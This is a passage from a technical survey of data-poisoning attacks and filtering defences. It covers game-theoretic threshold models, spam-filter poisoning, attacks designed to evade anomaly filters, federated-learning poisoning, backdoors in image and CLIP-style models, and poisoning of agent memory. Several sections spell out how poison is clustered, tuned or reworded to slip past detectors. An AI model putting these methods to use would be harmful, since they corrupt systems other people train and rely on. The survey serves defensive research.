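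Whether anyone attacks or defends can depend on the costs. *Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (2026) models vehicles that train a shared model, an attacker who chooses whether to poison it, and a defender who chooses whether to switch on protection. Suppose an attack succeeds 80% of the time without protection and 20% with it, and that attacking costs 0.5 and defending 0.3 on the same scale. Attacking is then worthwhile only against an unprotected system, and protection is worthwhile only when attacks are common enough. In equilibrium, the attacker attacks half the time and the defender defends half the time. If protection cost more than 0.6, the defender would never use it.

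The defender also chooses which quantity to threshold. In the classification game of *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016), the defender needs to consider only threshold rules, which reduces the number of candidate classifiers from about a million to 21 if there are 20 possible attacks. Those rules threshold how much the attacker would gain from the observed behaviour, whereas the scores described earlier measure how unusual an example is.

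### Public thresholds and unknown payoffs

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 study a "game of coding", in which the attacker earns a reward only if the defender accepts the data. In the simplest version, a data collector receives two reports of an unknown number, one honest and one from an attacker. The honest report is off by at most Δ, and the collector accepts the pair if the reports differ by no more than ηΔ. Two honest reports can differ by up to 2Δ, so η = 2 is the strictest sensible threshold. *Game of Coding* (2026) points out that, at this threshold, even a slightly inconsistent report makes the collector discard a usable estimate.

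*Game of Coding for Vector-Valued Computations* (2026) considers collectors that run as public code on a blockchain, where the attacker can read the exact threshold before sending anything. The collector works out the attacker's best reply to each threshold, then picks the threshold that gives the collector the best result. In a numerical example in *Learning from Acceptance* (Akbari Nodehi, Moradi and Maddah-Ali, 2026), the best value of η was 12.7, more than six times the strict minimum. A loose threshold can be best because the collector values having an answer and the attacker limits its manipulation to pass the filter. The best threshold depends on the payoffs assumed in the model.

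Akbari Nodehi and colleagues also drop the assumption that the defender knows the attacker's payoffs. Their collector tries different thresholds and sees only whether each pair of reports passes. It can calculate in advance the largest error an attacker could cause at any given threshold and acceptance rate, so it can judge each threshold by the acceptance rate it observes. They prove that the average shortfall from the best fixed threshold shrinks towards zero. The earlier *Game of Coding With an Unknown Adversary* (2025) evaluated only the threshold chosen at the end of a trial period. In a simulation of 100,000 rounds, the earlier method spent 45,920 rounds exploring, and the newer method's total shortfall was 37% lower.

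The simulated attacker in that experiment optimises only for the current round. The proof does not cover a patient attacker, who might accept worse results early on to teach the collector a bad threshold. *Game of Coding under Computation-Dependent Adversarial Noise* (2026) strengthens the attacker in another way, by letting the false reports depend on the input to the computation.

These games concern estimates from a few reports rather than filters for training sets. *MEMSAD* (2026) studies a detector closer to the filters discussed earlier. The detector looks for poison in the stored memory of AI agents and rejects entries that score more than κ standard deviations above the mean. *MEMSAD* proves that a Stackelberg equilibrium exists when the defender chooses κ from a bounded range. That equilibrium can still be bad for the defender if the mean and standard deviation come from poisoned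 data.

### Bargaining over repeated rounds

In *Interactive Trimming against Evasive Online Data Manipulation Attacks*, Fu, Ye and colleagues (2024) study a collector who receives a batch of data each round and trims everything above a chosen percentile. The attacker knows where the collector trimmed in the previous round. They compete between two limits. At the lower limit, x_L, the harm from poison equals the harm from trimming it, so trimming further would do more harm than good. The upper limit, x_R, is the largest value the collector expects the attacker to try, and the collector removes anything beyond it.

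An attacker plays "soft" by placing poison near x_L and "hard" by placing it near x_R. A collector plays soft by trimming near x_R and hard by trimming near x_L. Suppose hard poison does 10 units of harm and soft poison 2, while hard trimming itself does 8 and soft trimming 1. These numbers are illustrative, but their order is the one Fu and colleagues assume.

| | Soft poison | Hard poison |
|---|---|---|
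| Soft trimming | collector loses 3, attacker gains 2 | collector loses 11, attacker gains 10 |
| Hard trimming | collector loses 8, attacker gains 0 | collector loses 8, attacker gains 0 |

In a single round, the attacker has no reason to hold back, so the collector trims hard and loses 8 while the attacker gains nothing. Both would do better if the attacker were moderate and the collector trimmed softly, because the collector would lose only 3 and the attacker would gain 2. Fu and colleagues compare this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players who each follow their own interest end up worse off than if they had cooperated. If the game continues with no known end, the collector can offer to trim softly for as long as the attacker stays moderate.

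Their "tit-for-tat" rule does this. The collector starts soft, checks the quality of each batch, and switches to hard trimming for good once the quality falls below a trigger level. (Ordinary tit-for-tat copies the opponent's last move, so it would forgive an attacker who returned to soft play.) Let g be the gain per round from defecting and g − δ the gain from complying. Let d be the value today of a unit of gain next round, and p the chance that a defection passes the quality check. Complying for ever is worth (g − δ)/(1 − d), and defecting until caught is worth g/(1 − dp). The attacker complies if

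δ < g × (d − dp) / (1 − dp).

With d = 0.9 and p = 0.5, the attacker will give up as much as 82% of the gain from defecting. If defections pass 90% of the time, that limit falls to 47%. In the table above, an attacker who plays soft gives up 8 of a possible 10, or 80%, and so would comply in the first case and defect in the second. An attacker who cares only about the current round has d = 0 and never complies.

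Fu and colleagues set g to the average of the attacker's and the collector's gains from cooperating, assuming that the two are in symmetrical positions. A real attacker would consider only their own gain. The condition also assumes that a complying attacker never sets off the trigger. When data quality varies by chance, a false alarm will eventually end the cooperation even if nobody defects.

### The elastic rule

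To avoid this, Fu and colleagues propose an "elastic" rule that adjusts the threshold a little each round. Let T be the trimming percentile, A the percentile where the attacker places the poison, and N the nominal threshold. In their experiments the two sides move as follows:

- next T = N + k(A − N − 1)
- next A = N − 3 + k(T − N)

The constant k sets how strongly each side reacts. Trimming starts 3 points below the nominal threshold and poison 1 point above it. For k = 0.5, the rules give these positions, in percentile points relative to N:

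| Round | Trimming | Poison | Does the poison pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3.00 | +1.00 | no |
| 2 | 0.00 | −4.50 | yes |
| 3 | −2.75 | −3.00 | yes |
| 4 | −2.00 | −4.38 | yes |
| 5 | −2.69 | −4.00 | yes |
| 6 | −2.50 | −4.34 | yes |
| Limit | −2.67 | −4.33 | yes |

The collector ends up trimming about 2.7 points below the nominal threshold, and the poison ends up about 4.3 points below that threshold. The filter rejects the poison in the first round and accepts it in every later round. By trimming lower, the collector faces milder poison but also discards more genuine data.

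This conflicts with one of the paper's theorems, which states that the two sides' payoffs oscillate forever under the elastic strategy. Fu and colleagues derive the theorem from an analogy with two masses joined by a spring, which swing back and forth without friction. The theorem does not apply to the procedure used in their experiments, where each round multiplies the distance from the resting point by k, so the swings die out for any k below 1.

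Their cost figures are also evidence of convergence. For k = 0.5, they report a cost per round that falls from 0.608% over 5 rounds to 0.061% over 50. Those figures equal 3.04 divided by the number of rounds, but the poison settles 3.04 points below the nominal threshold when k = 0.1. Similarly, the figures for k = 0.1 approach 4.33 divided by the number of rounds, and 4.33 points is the distance for k = 0.5. The labels therefore seem to be swapped, and the cost falls mainly because they divide a nearly constant distance by more rounds.

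### Scripted attackers and small differences

Fu and colleagues ran their clustering experiments for 20 rounds and averaged the results over 100 repetitions. They also trained a support vector machine on Control, a data set of 600 examples, with the nominal threshold at the 95th percentile and an attack ratio of 0.4.

| Defence and attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No poison | 96.8% |
| No filter, poison at the 99th percentile | 95.5% |
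| Static threshold, poison at random above the 90th percentile | 95.1% |
| Static threshold, ideal attack 1 point inside it | 94.9% |
| Tit-for-tat | 96.1% |
| Elastic, k = 0.1 | 95.6% |
| Elastic, k = 0.5 | 95.7% |

Tit-for-tat recovers more than half of the 1.9 points that a static threshold loses under the ideal attack. But using no filter also beats both static thresholds, and it comes within 0.2 points of the elastic rules, which is about one example in a data set of 600.

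The comparison is also uneven. It tests the static threshold against an attacker who knows exactly where the threshold is and places the poison just inside it, but tests the elastic rules against one who follows the script above and settles well short of the threshold. The tit-for-tat result assumes that cooperation never breaks down. None of the simulated attackers looks for the best reply to an adaptive defence.

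The next elastic threshold depends only on where the attacker put the last batch of poison, so an attacker who knows the rule can predict the threshold and place the next batch just below it. For k = 0.5, the threshold and the poison then both settle about 1 point below the nominal threshold. The ideal attack on the static threshold puts its poison in the same place, so the elastic threshold loses its advantage. The rule as printed also loosens after extreme poison and tightens after mild poison, so it penalizes restraint instead of rewarding it. For example, a batch placed 4 points above the nominal threshold would fail, but it would raise the next threshold to 1.5 points above nominal.

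Fu and colleagues tested attackers who depart from the equilibrium and concluded that they gain less than those who follow it. But the results measure how much of the data left after filtering is poison, and by that measure the attacker who departed furthest did best. Against the elastic rule, poison made up 22.7% of the remaining data for that attacker and 14.4% for the one who followed the equilibrium. The conclusion could still hold if the smaller amount of poison did more harm, which these results do not measure.

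### Whether an attacker would cooperate

The case for bargaining depends on what the attacker wants. Fu and colleagues' attacker gains only from accepted poison, and so gains nothing under hard trimming. Such an attacker might be someone who inflates a product's ratings and needs the ratings system to keep working. Ou and Samavi's attacker also gains when the filter discards genuine data. In the example with soft and hard trimming, a saboteur who values the collector's whole loss would prefer the loss of 8 under hard trimming to the loss of 3 under mutual restraint, so threatening a stricter filter would encourage the attack.

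Without cooperation, repeated adaptation may not settle. If each side in Ou and Samavi's model replies only to the other's last move, they cycle through tightening and loosening, as in the two-filter example. *Optimal Design of Stealthy Attacks in Partially Observed Linear Systems* (2026) found that attacks escalated instead of cycling in a simulated control system. The defender knew the previous attack exactly and adjusted to it, but the attacker then redesigned the attack, and its size increased every round.

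*Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) assumes an attacker who knows the current model and data and wants only to increase the loss, with limits on how many tasks they can poison and how large each change can be. The defender limits how far training can move the model instead of filtering the data. This defence doesn't rely on the attacker's restraint or involve bargaining over a threshold, but it needs a realistic estimate of how much poisoning the attacker can do.

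## Experiments on small classifiers and data streams

Much of the theory covered so far came after an experiment on software that people were using. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) poisoned SpamBayes, an open-source spam classifier with more than 700,000 downloads. SpamBayes gives each word a score from 0 to 1, based on how much more common the word is in spam than in legitimate mail. It then combines the scores of up to 150 telling words into a score for the message. By default, a message that scores 0.15 or less counts as legitimate, one above 0.9 counts as spam, and anything in between is labeled "unsure".

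The attacker in this study can write any text in the body of an email, and the operator trains on that email, correctly labeled as spam. The dictionary attack is a version of the word-stuffing described at the start, with tens of thousands of ordinary words in each message. Suppose a word appears in 50 of 5,000 legitimate training messages and in 5 of 5,000 spam messages. Its basic score is 0.1%/(0.1% + 1%), or 0.09, which makes it good evidence that a message is legitimate. If the attacker adds 101 messages containing the word, it appears in 106 of 5,101 spam messages, and its score rises to 0.68. Each attack message raises the score of every such word it contains.

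With 10,000 training messages and 1% poison, a list of 90,000 common words from Usenet discussion groups made SpamBayes misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. A standard English dictionary did less damage because it lacked slang and common misspellings. The attack was larger than the 1% figure suggests. At 2% poison, the attack messages contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail combined, so a filter that scored messages by length would have caught them. Nelson and colleagues point out that an attacker could adapt to such a check, but they did not explore this further.

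They also tested a focused attack, which aims to block one particular email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attacker guesses some of the words the email will contain and sends spam full of them. With 300 attack messages and 5,000 training messages, guessing 30% of a target's words changed the classification of 60% of the targets. There were only 20 targets, so the 60% figure is approximate.

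### Rejecting messages by the harm they do

Nelson and colleagues proposed a filter called Reject On Negative Impact (RONI). Its score measures how much a message damages the classifier, instead of how unusual the message looks:

1. Draw 20 training messages and 50 test messages at random from the existing mail.
2. Train the classifier on the 20 messages, with and without the new message.
3. Count how many more test messages the classifier gets wrong when the new message is included.
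4. Repeat with five different draws, take the average, and reject the new message if the harm is above a threshold.

Training on a dictionary attack message always reduced the number of legitimate messages the classifier labeled correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while training on ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4. Any threshold between those values catches all the attack messages with no false positives. Nelson and colleagues call the experiment preliminary. It covered 120 ordinary spam messages and 15 trials of each of seven versions of the attack.

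RONI needs at least five extra training runs for every incoming message. The small training sets keep each run fast and make harm easier to detect, because one message among 21 has far more influence than one among 10,000. The existing mail must be clean enough to give a fair comparison. The attack messages were not designed to pass RONI, and an attacker who knew the threshold could try sending more messages with fewer words in each, so that none did enough harm to be rejected.

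RONI could not distinguish focused attack messages from ordinary spam. A focused attack targets an email that has not arrived yet, so testing on old mail may not reveal the harm. The same problem affects any defence that measures harm on examples the defender already has, if the attacker targets different ones.

### Moving the decision thresholds

The study's other defence leaves the poison in the training data and changes the cut-offs of 0.15 and 0.9. A dictionary attack raises the scores of both spam and legitimate mail, so messages may still be ranked correctly even when their scores are wrong. The defender trains SpamBayes on half the data, scores the other half, and uses those scores to pick new cut-offs. For any cut-off, some spam falls below it and some legitimate mail falls above it. The defender sets the lower cut-off where spam makes up 5% (or 10%) of these misplaced messages, and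 the upper one where it makes up 95% (or 90%).

With these cut-offs, SpamBayes never labelled legitimate mail as spam and labelled only a moderate amount of it "unsure". But it also labelled almost all spam "unsure", even with 1% poison. The user would have received the legitimate mail but had to sort through the spam by hand, which is most of what the attacker wanted. The attack had damaged the ranking as well as the scores, and new cut-offs could not repair the ranking.

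### Attacks built to pass five filters

In the spam study, the defender chose a defence after seeing the attack. In Koh and colleagues' experiments, the defender commits to a procedure first, and the attacker then designs poison to get through it. The defender fits one of the five scores described at the start (distance, slab, loss, subspace or nearest neighbour) to the mixed data, drops the highest-scoring 5% of each class, and trains a linear support vector machine on the rest. The attacker may add 3% poison, which is 124 emails for the Enron spam data.

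This attacker knows the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure, but not which of the five filters the defender will use. The same poisoned data must therefore get past all of them. Koh and colleagues test the attack against each filter separately and judge it by its result against the most effective one.

Their attacks combine two ideas. The first is to cluster the poison, which lowers its nearest-neighbour, subspace and loss scores. Their two-point theorem shows that clustering need not weaken the attack. The second is to search for the most damaging examples within the region that the distance and slab filters accept. The attacker can calculate this region from clean data because 3% poison barely moves it.

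Attacks on text data are more complicated because word counts must be whole numbers. The search may produce a count of 0.01 for a word, which the attacker has to round randomly to 0 or 1. Rounding leaves the average unchanged but pushes examples outwards. If 5,000 words each have a count of 0.01, the example has a length of about 0.7. After rounding, about 50 words have a count of 1, and the length is about 7. An example that was inside a distance threshold can therefore end up far outside it. To prevent this, Koh and colleagues limit the expected squared distance after rounding. They also repeat each rounded example two or three times to keep the poison clustered.

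### Three ways to search for the poison

The search is difficult because poison affects the test error only through the model the defender trains on it, so the attacker has to retrain the model to judge each candidate attack exactly. Koh and colleagues tried three shortcuts.

The influence attack improves the poison step by step. It estimates how a small change to a poisoned example would alter the trained model and, in turn, the model's loss on the test data. It then moves the example in the direction that most increases that loss. If the example leaves the region the filter accepts, the attack returns it to the nearest point inside. The calculation is slow, and the search can get stuck at a poor solution.

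The KKT attack is named after the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, which describe the solution of an optimisation problem. The attacker first chooses the bad model that the defender should end up with. This model should make many errors on the test data but fit the clean training data fairly well, because otherwise a small amount of poison could not make it the best fit. To find candidates, the attacker trains models on the clean data plus some test examples with their labels reversed. For each candidate, the attacker looks for two points, one per class, that pass the filter and whose combined effect on the weights cancels that of the clean data. For a support vector machine, this is a convex problem that standard software solves quickly.

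The min-max attack builds on the algorithm that Steinhardt and colleagues used for their certificates, which repeatedly adds the accepted example that the current model fits worst. With only 3% poison, the final model may still fit these examples badly, and the loss filter will then remove them. Koh and colleagues also require the chosen bad model to fit every poisoned example well. This draws training towards the bad model and gives the poison a low loss if the attack succeeds.

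On the Enron dataset, the influence attack took 286 minutes to reach a test error of 17%, even with a graphics processor. Without one, the min-max attack took 28 minutes and the KKT attack took 27 seconds. An attacker with an ordinary computer could therefore use the KKT attack to try dozens of candidate models in an afternoon.

### Results by data set

The table gives the test error with 3% poison, under whichever filter limited the attack most.

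| Data set | No poison | Influence | KKT | Min-max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron (spam) | 2.9% | 18.3% | 22.5% | 23.7% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 11.9% | too slow to run | 27.8% | 29.2% |
| Dogfish (photographs) | 1.3% | 8% | not tested | not tested |
| MNIST-1-7 (two digits) | 0.7% | little change | not tested | not tested |
| MNIST (ten digits) | 7.5% | not tested | not tested | 13.7% |

Koh and colleagues found that the influence attack raised the error on Enron to 13% with only 1% poison, or about 41 emails. The same share of poison raised the error on Dogfish to 5%.

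On Enron, 3% poison raised the error by about 21 percentage points. Koh and colleagues attribute this large effect to the way classifiers are trained. If the defender could minimise the number of errors, poison equal to 3% of the clean data could add at most 3 points to the error on the clean training data, because each poisoned example would count as at most one mistake. But doing this is computationally hard, so support vector machines instead minimise a loss that keeps growing as an example moves further onto the wrong side of the decision boundary. One distant example can then outweigh many genuine ones. A filter limits this distance, but the limit was too loose on Enron and IMDB.

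The Dogfish result is twice the highest error that Steinhardt and colleagues' attacks reached, even though those attacks used ten times as much poison. However, Steinhardt and colleagues' filter was stricter and measured distances from the true class centres. Koh and colleagues' attacker could also see the test images, which may matter more on a data set as small as Dogfish.

Suya and colleagues' later measurements, described earlier, help explain why Enron and IMDB were easier to attack. Their best attack on Enron did slightly more damage than any attack in the table, although it had to pass only the distance and slab filters.

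Of the five filters, the distance filter was essential, because without it an attacker could place poison as far away as they liked. Koh and colleagues found that the slab filter reduced the error by a few points on every data set. On Dogfish with 1% poison, for example, it cut the error from 8% to 5%. The loss filter reduced the error on Enron by a few points, mainly because rounding sometimes gave a poisoned email an unexpectedly high loss. The nearest-neighbour and subspace filters added almost nothing.

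### How older attacks fared

Earlier attacks did much worse on Enron. A version of the influence attack without clustering or the correction for rounding could not raise the error above 11%, because the loss and subspace filters removed many of its examples. The original min-max attack reached 10% error under the loss filter, even after Koh and colleagues had improved its handling of word counts. An attack that only reverses labels raised the error by 2 percentage points, although it had to evade just the distance filter.

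The filters reduced the harm from older attacks, which were not designed to evade them. Koh and colleagues describe these attacks as defeated, but that overstates the filters' success. An error of 10% is more than three times the error without poison, and a spam classifier that gets one email in ten wrong is not much use.

Koh and colleagues do not test how well a defender would do by responding to the attack, for example by combining the five filters, tightening the 5% rule or looking for clusters of similar examples. They expect that more sophisticated filters would stop these particular attacks, and that new attacks might then break those filters. They also exclude human inspection, which matters for text because a poisoned email in these experiments is only a list of word counts and may not correspond to any readable message.

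All the models are linear, too. Koh and colleagues warn that with a neural network, an attack that works for one random starting point might fail for another.

### When the attacker knows less

Koh and colleagues tested how much the attacks depended on the attacker's knowledge by repeating them on Enron without access to the test data. The attacker aimed for errors on the training data instead. The min-max attack reached 19.0% error, compared with 23.7% before, and the KKT attack reached 16.5%. Error under the influence attack fell the most, from 18.3% to 10.9%, because that attack had fitted its poison closely to the test emails.

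Next, the defender trained the model in ways the attacker didn't expect. In one test the defender made a single pass through the data instead of finding the exact best fit, and in another used logistic regression instead of a support vector machine. The attacks stayed effective against four of the filters, but the loss filter now greatly reduced the damage. To pass the loss filter, an attacker has to predict how well the defender's model will fit the poison, and that prediction fails if the model is different. Keeping the training method private might therefore help a defender, but the benefit could be temporary, because an attacker can leave a wider margin by choosing poison with a lower expected loss.

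In all these tests the attacker still had the clean training data. Koh and colleagues did not test a substitute, but they expect a large, similar data set to work nearly as well, because their attacks use the clean data mainly through an average.

Koh and colleagues varied the defender's regularisation from a tenth to ten times the level the attacker had planned for. Under the distance filter, more regularisation generally meant more error. This was unexpected, because regularisation keeps a model's weights small, which limits how much any single example can change the model. Their explanation is that a heavily restricted model cannot fit both the poison and the genuine data, and ends up fitting the genuine data badly. With the weakest regularisation, error fell below 10% under the influence attack but still reached 22% under the min-max attack.

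Stronger regularisation sometimes helped the loss filter, because the model changed enough to give the poison a high loss, so defenders should not always regularise less. Koh and colleagues also cite a 2019 image recognition study by Demontis and colleagues, in which stronger regularisation made poisoning less effective. That study used no filter and had few training examples for the number of features, so overfitting may have been a larger part of the problem.

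### Learning from a stream

In the experiments above, the defender trains on a complete data set. Many systems instead update their model as each example arrives. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019), in *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, studied a linear classifier updated this way. Each time the filter accepts an example, the classifier adjusts slightly to fit it better. The defender fits the filter to clean data beforehand, so the threshold is fixed, and the attacker knows the threshold.

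Each step moves the weights in the direction of the example's features, or in the opposite direction if the label is negative. An attacker can therefore move the weights in a chosen direction by submitting examples that point that way. A filter can stop this only if it rejects all such examples.

Suppose the data has one feature, and the class averages are +2 and −2. If the filter accepts values within 1.5 of their class average, every accepted positive example lies between 0.5 and 3.5, and every accepted negative example lies between −3.5 and −0.5. Both kinds push the weight up, because each value has the same sign as its label, so no amount of accepted poison can reverse the classifier. If the filter accepts values within 3 of the average, the attacker can submit −1 with a positive label and push the weight down.

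Wang and colleagues prove similar results for many features. A filter that only limits an example's length is always weak, because it accepts short examples in every direction. Against such a filter, the attacker needs roughly the same number of poisoned examples each time they halve the remaining distance to their target. A filter on distance to the class centre is weak once its threshold is large enough to include the origin, the point where every feature is zero. With many features, a distance threshold has to be large, so this can easily happen. The slab filter can be strict along the line between the class centres without rejecting most of the genuine data.

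The experiments tested the three filters on breast cancer records, film reviews, handwritten digits, and pictures of bags and sandals. The attacker knew the whole stream, added 80 to 200 examples at the end, and tried to reverse the classifier. The slab filter was the strongest. On some data it could keep 70% to 80% of the clean examples and still fall in the range where the theory rules out a successful attack. An adapted version of Koh and colleagues' clustered attack was ineffective. That attack aims to change the best fit to a complete data set, which this classifier never calculates.

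In a more realistic test, the attacker controlled 10% of the stream at random positions, could not see future data, and tried to cause as many errors as possible while the classifier was learning. The slab filter again did best on all four data sets. Thresholds that kept 70% or 90% of the clean examples usually gave the lowest error. Stricter thresholds slowed learning by removing too much genuine data, and looser ones let the poison take effect too quickly.

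The difficulty of the task also mattered. Wang and colleagues compare two artificial problems in which the attacker adds one poisoned example for every ten clean ones and the filter limits only length. The first problem has a single feature that takes the values +1 and −1. Each clean example teaches the classifier everything it needs, and the attacker can cause errors on at most 10% of clean examples. The second has 10,000 features, and each clean example involves only one of them. The attacker can almost certainly cause errors on at least half of the first million clean examples, because about 1,000 poisoned examples arrive between consecutive clean examples that involve a given feature, and each poisoned example can shift all 10,000 weights slightly.

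This experiment differs in several ways from the one in which Koh and colleagues did damage on IMDB, so the slab filter's success here doesn't necessarily contradict their result. Wang and colleagues reduced each review to 100 features, while Koh and colleagues used 89,527. The stricter thresholds rejected 20% to 30% of the clean data instead of 5%, and the attacker could not influence the class centres. In the first set of tests, an attack also counted as successful only if it moved the model close to its exact opposite, and a filter that prevents this may still let an attacker do considerable harm. The result is good evidence that a strict slab filter fitted to clean data works on a problem with few features, but weak evidence that it works on raw text.

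A stream also lets an attacker prepare the model for a later attack. *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (Pang et al., 2021) describes an attack on image classifiers that begins with a series of poisoned batches. These batches leave accuracy almost unchanged but make the model unusually sensitive to a later "trigger" batch, and a single update on that batch causes a large drop in accuracy. The attacker adjusts each batch to the current state of the model, which requires more access than most data contributors have. A defender who measures the harm done by each batch separately, as RONI does for each message, would find little wrong until the trigger arrives.

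## Experiments on neural networks, shared training and language-model data

The linear classifiers in the experiments so far use features their designers supply, but a neural network learns its own. Its later layers turn each image into a list of a few hundred numbers, which are its internal features, and images the network treats alike get similar lists. A defender can score examples on these features, where a backdoor may stand out even if the images look normal.

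### Backdoors in a network's internal features

Tran, Li and Madry (2018) built a filter on this idea in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*. It applies the spectral method described earlier to one label at a time:

1. Train a network on all the data, including any poison.
2. Collect the internal features of every image with a given label.
3. Find the direction along which those features vary most.
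4. Score each image by its distance from the average along that direction, remove the highest scorers, and train again.

The filter works because the network learns to treat the trigger as strong evidence for the attacker's label. It recognizes genuine cat pictures by their resemblance to other cats but puts poisoned images in the "cat" class only because of the trigger, so it represents the two groups differently. The defender still has to decide how many images to remove. Tran and colleagues removed 1.5 times the maximum number of poisoned images they assumed the class contained, so their threshold depends on a guess about the poison share.

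A backdoor can work without this separation. Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, designed attacks that avoid it. Some of the images that carry the trigger keep their correct labels, so the trigger alone doesn't always predict the attacker's label. The network therefore learns a weaker link between the two, which a stronger trigger can still activate later. The poisoned images also overlap with the genuine ones in the network's internal features.

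Suppose 5% of the images in a class are poisoned, and the poisoned and genuine images each have a standard deviation of 1 along the filter's direction. If the two groups' centres are 4 standard deviations apart, removing the 5% of images that score highest along that direction catches about 92% of the poison. If the centres are 1 standard deviation apart, it catches about 23%, and most of the images it removes are genuine. The direction is also harder to find at the smaller separation, because the poison raises the variance along it by 5%, compared with 76% at the larger one.

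### Updates from many participants

In federated learning, many participants train a shared model without pooling their data. In each round, every participant trains the model on its own data and sends a proposed weight update to a server, which combines the updates. The server never sees the training examples, so it can filter only the updates.

*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) showed how an attacker can hide poisoned updates within the normal variation between honest ones. Suppose the server takes the median of 50 participants' values for each weight, and an attacker controls 10 of the participants. A majority is 26 values, so the attacker needs 16 honest values to lie further out than the poisoned ones in the chosen direction. That is 40% of the 40 honest values, and in a normal distribution 40% of values lie more than 0.25 standard deviations above the mean. If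 all 10 corrupted participants send the average plus 0.25 standard deviations, the median moves at least that far. With 24 corrupted participants, the attacker needs only two of the 26 honest values, and the shift can grow to 1.43 standard deviations. The attacker can estimate the average and the spread from genuine data held by the corrupted participants.

A shift of 0.25 standard deviations is small for one weight, but the attack applies it to every weight and can repeat it in every round. If a model has d weights that vary independently, an honest update typically lies √d standard deviations from the average, while a poisoned one lies only a quarter as far away. A distance filter would therefore rate the poisoned updates as more normal than the honest ones. A nearest-neighbour score would do the same, because the poisoned updates are identical to one another. Baruch and colleagues found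 that corrupting 20% of participants was enough to reduce a CIFAR-10 model's accuracy by 50%.

If a server checks several properties of each update, an attacker can adapt to all of the checks at once. Earlier adaptive attacks typically added a penalty for looking unusual, and the attacker had to tune its weight by hand. AutoAdapt, which Krauß and colleagues (2024) describe in *Automatic Adversarial Adaption for Stealthy Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*, treats each filter's normal range as a constraint and searches for an effective update that satisfies all of them. Each extra check still narrows the range of updates the server accepts, but the attacker no longer has to balance effectiveness against stealth by hand.

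### Scoring what the attack needs

An attacker can often remove whatever makes poisoned data look unusual. In *TraceGuard*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) try to score properties that the attack needs to work. Their filter cleans datasets of captioned images, which are used to train models such as CLIP. A few poisoned pairs can change a model trained on many genuine ones only if they push the model in the same direction, and this may leave a pattern across the whole dataset.

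TraceGuard measures six such patterns. For example, it checks whether an image's caption resembles the captions of the ten most similar images. It also measures how often phrases recur across the collection, and whether deleting a phrase makes a caption fit its neighbours better. It then looks for examples that rank near the top on several measures, and uses the rankings to set a threshold for how much of the data to remove. Because the rankings include the poisoned examples, the threshold is fitted to data that contains the poison.

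Li and colleagues tested 19 attack configurations. On average, TraceGuard removed 98.4% of the poisoned examples and 5.4% of the genuine ones. Models trained on the filtered data had an attack success rate of at most 1% in 13 of the 19 configurations.

When TraceGuard's adaptive removal amount was replaced with a fixed 5%, five attacks succeeded between 59% and 100% of the time, compared with at most 3.2% under the full method. These results are only partly evidence against fixed percentages, because for two of the attacks, BadCLIP++ and MP-Nav, the full method also removed 5% of the data and did better by choosing different examples. TraceGuard looks for a sharp drop in scores after a small group at the top and can revise its selection accordingly. Without that step, both attacks succeeded about as often as with no filter.

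The amount of data a filter removes matters more when there is a lot of poison. When BadCLIP++ poison made up 20% of the data, a rule that removes 5% of the data could catch at most a quarter of the poison, and the attack succeeded 97.6% of the time. TraceGuard removed about 20% of the data and cut the success rate to 4%. In the same series of tests, it found none of the poison at four poison shares below 5%, although it discarded 10% of the data each time. Yet it found all of the poison in the main test, where the figures imply a poison share of about 0.3%. Its success evidently depends on details of the dataset as well as on the amount of poison.

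Li and colleagues then gave the attacker full knowledge of the filter and let it vary the wording attached to the poisoned images, alter the images slightly, or do both. The table gives selected results for three attacks, including the Text-Guided Backdoor, which targets image search. Attack success rates are averages over three training runs.

| Attack | Poison detected | Success without filter | Success with filter |
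|---|---|---|---|
| Text-Guided Backdoor, original | 100% | 26.5% | 1.6% |
| Text-Guided Backdoor, two wordings | 12.7% | 33.9% | 16.5% |
| BadCLIP++, original | 100% | 87.4% | 4.2% |
| BadCLIP++, four wordings | 100% | 87.3% | 9.0% |
| BadCLIP++, four wordings and altered images | 1% | 8.1% | 10.2% |
| MP-Nav, original | 100% | 94.3% | 0.7% |
| MP-Nav, altered images | 75% | 3.9% | 0.8% |

For BadCLIP++ and MP-Nav, the results support the idea behind TraceGuard. Varying the wording did not hide the poison, and altering the images made the attacks nearly useless even without a filter. The Text-Guided Backdoor is a counterexample. Using two wordings cut detection from 100% to 12.67%, a drop much too large to be chance, with no sign that it weakened the attack. The attack appeared to get stronger, but that may be chance because its success rates vary widely between training runs, with a standard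 deviation of about 19 points for the 33.9% measured without a filter.

A filter with a high detection rate can still fail to stop an attack. TraceGuard removed 91% of the poisoned examples in an attack called ToxicTextCLIP, but the attack's success rate rose slightly, from 93.1% to 94.0%. In a separate control, removing every poisoned example reduced the success rate to 1.55%, so the few examples TraceGuard missed were enough to sustain the attack.

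When the data contained no poison, TraceGuard still removed 5% to 10% of the examples in single-source collections and 20% of those in a mixed collection. Within the mixed collection, it rejected 41% of the examples from one source and 6% of those from another. Spectral filters pose the same risk to small genuine groups, since a filter that looks for shared patterns will also find harmless ones.

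### Malware with misleading labels

TraceGuard looks for unusual relationships between images and text. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies an attack in which the examples are ordinary and only their labels are wrong. Developers of machine-learning malware detectors often take their labels from antivirus products. Antivirus engines rely heavily on short, specific patterns in a file, whereas a learned detector usually summarises the whole file. A small change to the file can reverse the antivirus verdict while leaving the learned detector's features almost the same. The attacker doesn't need access to the training labels, because the antivirus software supplies the wrong ones.

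The attack, called Bi-Iocane, aimed to make detectors accept 30 malicious programs and block 30 harmless ones. In the largest test, the attacker added about 100 slightly different poisoned files for each of the 60 programs, or about 3.7% of the training data in total. Yang and colleagues trained eight kinds of detector, first with labels from Microsoft Defender and then with combined labels from 13 antivirus engines. The detectors' average performance on ordinary files barely changed.

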